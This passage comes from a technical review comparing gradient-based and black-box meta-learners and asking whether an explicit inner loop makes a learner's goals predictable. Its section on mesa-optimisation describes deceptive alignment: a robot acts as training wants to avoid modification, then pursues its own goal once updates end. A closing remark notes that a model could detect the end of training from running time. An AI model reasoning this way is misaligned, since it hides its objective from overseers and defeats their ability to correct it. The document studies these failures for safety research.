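and then outputs $f_{\theta}(q)$. A person chooses the squared error and the gradient step. The outer loop learns the matrices that produce the keys and values, so it determines what the small network has to predict, and from what. In the layers of *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), the outer loop also learns the starting fast weights, as in MAML, and the step sizes. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a different target, the network's own internal representation at the next position.

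von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replace the single gradient step with a solver. At every token, their layer finds the linear map from keys to values with the smallest total squared error on everything read so far, plus a penalty on large weights. The solver is the conjugate gradient method, which usually needs far fewer steps than gradient descent on such problems. They relate the design to Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizers, with the difference that a person supplies the optimiser and training discovers only the objective.

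Tandon and colleagues' full model has the inner objective closest to the real task. As it processes text, it takes gradient steps on its next-token prediction error, which is also the error it is evaluated on at test time. The outer loop learns the starting weights, so this is essentially MAML applied to a stream of text.

| Design | Chosen by hand | Learned in the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value layers | Form of the loss, gradient step | Keys, values and queries; in some versions also starting fast weights and step sizes |
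| MesaNet | Squared error, linear model, solver | Keys, values and queries; weight given to each token; size of the penalty |
| End-to-end test-time training | Next-token loss, gradient step, which layers change | Starting weights and the layers that stay fixed |

A gradient step on a learned objective may lower the loss without improving performance on the task. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied key-value layers in a language model and two kinds of vision model. When they ran more inner steps at test time than in training, the inner loss fell, but the language model and the view-synthesis model got worse at their tasks. Extra steps had helped MAML on sine curves, but its inner loss was the task's own error.

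They then retrained the models from scratch with the sign of the inner gradient reversed, so that every inner step increased the inner loss. The language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 16.19 instead of 16.43, and the image classifier's accuracy was 79.6% instead of 79.3%. The outer loop can compensate for the reversed sign by learning values with the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues prove that a broad class of these layers is equivalent to a form of linear attention, which a black-box learner might use anyway. Their analysis doesn't cover end-to-end test-time training.

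There is very little evidence on how these designs handle shifted tasks. Tandon and colleagues trained their models on web text and then on books, and tested them mainly on other books. Von Oswald and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested on up to 32,000. MesaNet handled the longer sequences much better than an ordinary transformer, but the task stayed the same, and a simple transformer that attends only to the last 1,024 tokens did about as well. In another test, the models saw 100 examples of scrambled words and had to unscramble new ones. With 1 billion parameters, MesaNet got 10.1% right and the transformer 7.0%. Unscrambling is probably rare in training text, so this is weak evidence in MesaNet's favour, but the test didn't control how unfamiliar the task was.

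### Costs and failures

The most obvious drawback is the extra computation. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for 100 ARC puzzles, or about seven minutes per puzzle. MesaNet's solver uses many times the arithmetic of simpler recurrent layers, but a version that stopped once the solution was accurate enough averaged about nine steps and did as well as one that always took 30.

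The model may overfit because a task may supply only a few examples. Unlike MAML, ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare the starting weights for updates on so little data. Shuffling and transforming the examples and training only a small adapter all help limit overfitting. The drop on Boolean Expressions shows that updates can still harm a skill the model already had. Discarding the adapter after each task keeps that harm from carrying over to the next one.

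A model that keeps updating on one long text can't start afresh so easily. To protect what the model learned in training, Tandon and colleagues update only the last quarter of its blocks and give each of those blocks a second set of weights that stays fixed. They also average each step over about 1,000 tokens, since steps on single tokens can make the gradients explode. Their model predicts long texts slightly better than one with full attention, but it loses details. It retrieved a password hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

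Test-time training also depends on useful feedback. Without labelled examples, the model has to generate its own practice problems or answers. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that failed a question about counting ways to place parentheses. The model generated five practice problems that were near-copies of the question and didn't teach the necessary reasoning. After training on them, it still answered 2 instead of 4.

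Another approach rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), this improved a small model on 40 competition problems and remained stable, but on about 17,000 problems performance rose and then fell. The reward reinforces a mistake when most of the model's answers to a question are wrong, which is most likely on the unfamiliar problems the updates are meant to help with.

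### Better adaptation or just more computation?

A gain from test-time training doesn't show that the original model failed because the tasks were unfamiliar. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, argue that even large models lack the capacity to represent everything well at once, and that updating on one task lets a model concentrate its capacity on the concepts that matter there. Accuracy can therefore rise on familiar tasks too. In the linear-layer table above, the error also falls slightly on a task from the pretraining distribution.

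The updates also use computation that a model with fixed weights could use in other ways, such as writing out longer reasoning. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) finds that, on long prompts, a small amount of training on the prompt is a better use of computation than longer reasoning. It attributes this to attention becoming too diluted to pick out the relevant passage, a problem of length that can also occur on familiar tasks. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) is more relevant to unfamiliar tasks, because its theory implies that extra reasoning with fixed weights can make the answer worse if the training data rarely covered what the task requires. This is a reason to try weight updates on such tasks, but it doesn't show that they work.

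Models can also perform well with fixed weights. Akyürek and colleagues list a score of 82.8% on ARC for OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers. This is far above their own method's score, though o3 was also much more capable than their Llama models to begin with.

*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) reports the most careful recent experiment on the amount of test-time training. It pretrained two small networks, VARC and TRM, only on ARC's own training puzzles or not at all, which avoids the doubt that arises with language models about what the model has already seen. For a puzzle with three examples, the network trained on about 15,000 pairs under the smaller test-time budget and about 300,000 under the larger one, counting repeats and transformed copies.

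More test-time updates raised the score in all 20 comparisons, with a median gain of 6.1 percentage points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. The amount of pretraining and the number of predictions in the final vote stayed the same within each comparison, so the gain came from the additional updates. They also increased VARC's computing time from two or three minutes per puzzle to about half an hour. Each result comes from a single run.

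Without pretraining, VARC started each puzzle from random weights and reached 35.5%, against 40.0% with the best pretraining. Most of its learning therefore happened through gradient descent at test time, which had little skill from earlier puzzles to repair. TRM depended more on pretraining, which raised its best score from 19.6% to 37.5%.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck did not test a version that used the same computing time with fixed weights, or vary how far the test puzzles were from the training puzzles. An experiment that did both could separate adaptation to unfamiliar tasks from the general benefit of more computation. If the updates correct for unfamiliar tasks, their lead over fixed weights at equal computing time should grow with distance from the training tasks. The lead should be about as large on familiar tasks as on unfamiliar ones if the updates mainly add computation or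 specialisation. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a large in-context learner.

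## Does an explicit gradient inner loop make a learner's behaviour predictable?

A meta-learner can score well on unfamiliar tasks and still be hard to predict, because the score doesn't reveal what the learner is optimising. Hubinger and colleagues call the loss or reward that people choose for training the base objective. A mesa-optimizer's own objective, which no programmer chose, is the mesa-objective. They relate the two like this:

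$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\big],\qquad \pi_{\theta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

- $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_{\theta}$ is the behaviour they produce.
- The first formula describes training, which picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on the base objective.
- The second describes the model, which picks the behaviour that scores best on its own objective. This assumes that the model optimises perfectly.

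Training scores only the behaviour that results from the learned objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$, not the objective itself. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, with a reward for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for anything red behave identically in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red boxes, the second agent still navigates skilfully, but it goes to a box. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the same point about next-word prediction, where the learned objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data.

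Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that work like RL² came closer than other existing research to producing mesa-optimisers, because it trains a network to do reinforcement learning in its activations. They distinguished this from meta-optimisation, in which people deliberately improve an optimiser such as gradient descent. MAML is closer to meta-optimisation, because a person wrote the code for its inner optimiser.

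### What an engineer controls

Both kinds of meta-learner start every new task from the same fixed point, which the outer loop learned, as in the general scheme Hoppmann and Scholz describe. They differ in what happens next and in how much of it an engineer controls.

| | MAML | Learned update rule | Recurrent network, or transformer in context | Test-time training of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
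| Who sets the inner loss | Engineer | Engineer, or outer loop if the loss is learned | Outer loop, if the network has an inner loss at all | Engineer |
| Who sets the update rule | Engineer | Outer loop | Outer loop | Engineer |
| Who sets the number of steps | Engineer | Engineer | Nobody: there are no separate gradient steps | Engineer |
| Where the starting weights come from | Outer loop | Random choice or outer loop | Outer loop; they never change | Ordinary pretraining |
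| Where the adaptation is | Weights | Weights and the rule's memory | Hidden state or other activations | Adapter weights and activations |
| What an engineer can log | Loss, gradient and weight change at each step | The same, plus the rule's output | Inputs, outputs and raw activations | Loss, gradient and adapter change, plus raw activations |
| How to stop or undo it | Stop the steps, restore the weights | Stop the steps, restore weights and memory | Stop adding examples, clear the hidden state or prompt | Stop the steps, delete the adapter, clear the prompt |

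Adaptation in the weights doesn't always come from gradient descent. Finn and Levine describe a further design,

$$\hat y^{*}=f\big(x^{*};\ g(\mathcal{D};\phi)\big),$$

in which a network $g$ reads the task's data $\mathcal{D}$ and outputs the weights of a second network $f$. They point out that $g$ could simply copy the data into those weights and leave $f$ to do the learning. An engineer could then save and restore the weights as easily as in MAML, but would know no more about the procedure than with a recurrent network.

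### The case for an explicit loop

The main advantage of an explicit gradient inner loop is that anyone can read the loss it is meant to reduce. With MAML, an engineer can also check in the log whether the gradient steps are reducing that loss. A recurrent network's objective, if it has one, has to be inferred from its behaviour or activations.

Hubinger and colleagues give two arguments for building optimisation in by hand: a model that already contains a strong optimiser gains less from learning another one, and designers may be able to specify the inner objective directly or train it. They suggest combining a model that predicts the base reward with a hand-written optimiser that uses its predictions. Training would then penalise a wrong prediction even if it led to good behaviour. But the model could still predict the wrong reward on unfamiliar tasks, so they don't claim that this design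 guarantees the right objective.

An explicit loop also lets an engineer limit how far adaptation moves the weights. If the engineer scales any gradient longer than $G$ down to length $G$, then $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ move the weights by at most $K\alpha G$. For example, five steps of size 0.01 with $G=1$ move them by at most 0.05.

Limiting how far the weights can move only loosely limits how much behaviour can change, however. In the model $\hat y=wx$, a change of 0.05 in $w$ moves the prediction at $x=1$ by 0.05. In the model $\hat y=abx$ with $a=100$, the same change in $b$ moves it by 5. The outer loop chooses $a$, so it can largely undo a limit that an engineer set by hand. A useful limit would have to apply to the change in the network's outputs, which an engineer can check only on the available inputs.

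Black-box learners can also be reset, which weakens reversibility as an argument for an explicit gradient inner loop. Restoring MAML's starting weights removes everything it learned from a task, but clearing a recurrent network's hidden state does the same, and RL² does this whenever a new environment begins. Neither kind of reset undoes an action the agent has already taken. An engineer can also record a black-box learner's error after each example, but gradient descent adds control over how far the learner adapts to the same data.

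### Starting weights can decide the outcome

Gradient descent on the right loss can still produce the wrong behaviour. Take the mazes with red doors, and suppose a learner gives every object the score

$$s=w_1\cdot\text{door}+w_2\cdot\text{red},$$

where each feature is 1 if the object has it and 0 otherwise. The agent walks to the object with the highest score. On a new task it sees only red doors, with a correct score of 1, and adapts by gradient descent on the squared error. Both features are always 1, so both weights always change by the same amount.

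If the outer loop left the starting weights at $w_1=0$ and $w_2=0.8$, they end at 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is then zero, so further steps change nothing. A blue door scores 0.1 and a red box 0.9, so the agent walks to the box. If the starting weights were swapped, it would walk to the door, and the final loss would be the same. The starting weights therefore determine which goal the agent pursues, even though the engineer wrote the loss and the update rule.

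A few blue doors in the new task's data would correct this, because their gradient changes only $w_1$. The correction therefore requires data that separate the two goals, as it would for a black-box learner. In reinforcement learning, the agent collects the data itself. If its starting weights send it only towards red objects, it may never find a blue door. MAML's exploration failed in a similar way in Xiong and colleagues' sparse navigation task.

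Starting weights can also contain a second learner. A language model that receives gradient updates at test time still learns from its prompt, by a procedure that nobody wrote. Finn and Levine's universality theorem implies that even MAML's starting weights could in principle contain a black-box learner. An explicit gradient inner loop therefore doesn't rule out a hidden objective in a learner within the weights.

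A falling loss also does not prove that a model's objective is getting closer to the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues note that a weight update after a mistake could leave the objective unchanged and improve the model's planning until it makes no mistakes that anyone detects. Their most extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective behaves as intended during training to avoid being modified. They illustrate it with a robot that runs five episodes, with weight updates only after the first two. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first episode, an update changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three.

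For this to happen, the model needs an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the updates will end. Nothing suggests that the small meta-learners in the comparison experiments meet these conditions. If a more capable system did, its training loss would still be very low.

### Adapting well to the wrong loss

A learner can also fail because its inner loss is wrong for the new task. Suppose it must keep a building it has never seen at 20°C, and its inner loss is the squared difference between the thermometer's reading and 20. Every thermometer in training was accurate, but the one in this building hangs by a draughty window and reads 10 degrees too low. With the starting weights, the room settles at 15°C, so the thermometer reads 5°C. Each gradient step removes a fifth of the gap between the reading and 20, so repeated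 steps bring the room close to 30°C.

| Gradient steps | Thermometer reading | Inner loss | Real temperature | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 225 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 144 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 92 | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 24 | 25.1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 2.6 | 28.4 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 19.8 | 0.03 | 29.8 | 9.8 |

A learner that did not adapt would leave the room 5 degrees too cold, while the one that adapts almost perfectly makes it nearly 10 degrees too hot, even though its log shows steady progress. Holding back some readings to decide when to stop would not help, because they come from the same thermometer. A second thermometer in the middle of the room would reveal the problem by the fifth step.

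A black-box learner that had learned to follow the reading would make the same mistake. One that had learned only corrections within its training range might do better. If no training building had needed more than 6 extra degrees, it might stop at 21°C. This would be luck, because the same limit would leave the room 9 degrees too cold if the thermometer were accurate and the building really needed 15 extra degrees.

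Hubinger and colleagues would call the faulty thermometer an outer alignment problem, a mismatch between the objective people specified and what they wanted. The red doors are an inner alignment problem, a mismatch between the specified objective and the one the model pursues. An explicit inner loop helps with the second problem by making part of the inner objective visible, but it doesn't make the specified loss match what people wanted.

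### Competence, objective and inspection

"Predictable" can refer to three separate properties. A learner has competence under shift if it still performs well on unfamiliar tasks, stability of the objective if it pursues the same goal there as in training, and ease of inspection if a person can find out how it adapts, preferably before it does any harm. The heating learner still overheats the room, even though it is competent at reducing its loss, its objective never changes and its log is easy to read.

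Almost all the experiments that compare the two kinds of meta-learner measured competence. Finn and Levine recorded error and accuracy as tasks moved away from the training distribution, and Xiong and colleagues recorded reward. When an agent in Xiong and colleagues' navigation task kept walking towards the old goals, its low reward alone couldn't show whether it had failed to learn where the new goal was or was skilfully pursuing an old one.

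Other experiments tested the objective more directly, but did not compare gradient-based with black-box meta-learners. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in 2022 that an agent can keep its skills in a new environment and use them for the wrong goal, even when the training reward was correct. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied how the choice of training objective affects it. Some agents trained to maximise their average reward on randomly varied grid worlds still learned the wrong goal.

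The alternative was to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in an environment and the reward the agent gets. Suppose 1% of the training mazes contain a blue door and a red box. An agent that always heads for red loses only 1% of the average reward, so training that stops slightly short of the best average could produce it. But its regret in those few mazes is as large as possible, so minimising the largest regret would rule it out. The paper proves a general result of this kind, and its regret-based methods were more robust in practice, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

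There is less evidence on whether people can predict a learner's behaviour by inspecting it. Goldie and colleagues rated the interpretability of learned update rules, but they relied on their own subjective judgement. Black-box learners can sometimes be interpreted, and Mikulik and colleagues showed this on simple tasks by translating the learners' hidden states. MAML's inner loop can be written in one line, but its starting weights are as hard to interpret as any other network's. An engineer who knows only that the loss fell from 4 to 1 can't tell what the network will do with an input that isn't in the data.

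### Is learned search the right thing to worry about?

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an internal search, and a system's behaviour isn't enough to show whether it runs one. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything. They acknowledge that there is no general, precise definition of an optimiser, and describe their work as speculative.

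*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, an online essay, argues that if even humans don't meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer, there is little reason to expect mesa-optimizers to be the main source of such failures. It proposes dropping the reference to search and worrying about any system whose abilities carry over to new situations while its goal does not. For example, a small network that does no search can learn to head for the nearest key in a game where keys matter only because they open chests. On this view, a gradient inner loop doesn't remove the danger, because the starting weights in the maze example sent the agent to the red box without any hidden search.

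The opposite complaint is that the definition can make harmless systems sound dangerous. A participant in the online discussion *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* thinks some inner searches are probably benign, such as a bandit learner updating its estimates of each machine, and others are probably dangerous. RL² could succeed on bandits by doing little more than counting wins for each machine, which resembles a thermostat's feedback more than a planner's search. The same participant warns that restrictions on an outer optimiser may not apply to the processes it produces. This applies to MAML too, because capping the number of gradient steps doesn't limit what the adapted network computes.

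Search still deserves special attention because a planner with the wrong objective can find new ways to pursue it in situations so strange that a learned habit would probably work poorly. The heating example suggests that the same concern applies to any strong adaptation to a wrong objective, whether a person wrote the optimiser or training produced it.

### Design advice

The evidence supports some precautions much better than others, and usually only for competence.

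| Advice | For competence under shift | For the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more varied tasks | Tested: often helps | Tested in grid worlds: not enough alone |
| Emphasise tasks that separate the intended goal from its proxies | Only argued | Tested in grid worlds through regret-based training: helps |
| Publish error against task distance | Tested as a measurement | Only argued |
| Limit the number and size of steps | Partly tested | Only argued |
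| Test beyond the trained number of steps | Tested: exposes failures | Only argued |
| Check a measure that the inner loop doesn't optimise | Tested: exposes failures | Only argued |

More varied training gave Goddard and colleagues' transformers a general procedure for linear tasks, and it helped the learned optimisers of Moudgil and colleagues. Hubinger and colleagues, however, expect variety to make mesa-optimizers more likely. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of possible behaviours. In their toy model, training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of task that need completely different behaviour. It can tune fixed habits for each kind, or spend $f(x)$ bits on building a learner that does $x$ bits of its own search on whatever task it meets. Training then chooses the $x$ that maximises

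$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose $P=1000$ and $f(x)=10x^2$. With 10 kinds of task, the best split is 99.75 bits per task from fixed habits and 0.5 from search. With 100 kinds, it is 7.5 from habits and 5 from search, and with 1,000, all 10 bits come from search. This pressure towards search is partly welcome, because the designer of a meta-learner wants a general inner procedure. But it also means that designers who train on varied tasks should test which goal the learner pursues, including on tasks where the intended goal and its likely proxies conflict.

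Finn and Levine reported error as a function of task distance, as did Goddard and colleagues. This takes little effort, and a single average over "unseen tasks" would have hidden the difference between learners that fail gradually and those that fail at a threshold. It would also be useful to report how often the agent pursues each possible goal at each distance, since error alone doesn't show its objective.

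Limiting the number of gradient steps involves a trade-off, because the extra steps that reduce error on unfamiliar tasks also overheat the room when the loss is wrong. Vítků and colleagues' check on learned steps and Tandon and colleagues' protected weights are related safeguards, but those experiments measured only performance. Finn and Levine ran extra steps but did not test whether capping them or restoring the weights works as a safeguard. A reasonable default is a fixed limit that the system can exceed only after an independent check, such as the second thermometer, though this recommendation rests on argument rather than experiment.

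Even a learner with a strict limit needs testing beyond it, because someone may later raise the limit. MAML stayed accurate in Finn and Levine's test of this kind, but Vítků and colleagues' learned optimiser failed. Such tests should record performance on the real task as well as the inner loss, since one did not track the other in Liu and colleagues' key-value layers. A black-box learner needs the equivalent test with longer sequences of examples. Hubinger and colleagues add that a deceptive model could infer that training is over from differences such as running time, so a long test would have to match real use closely to catch one.
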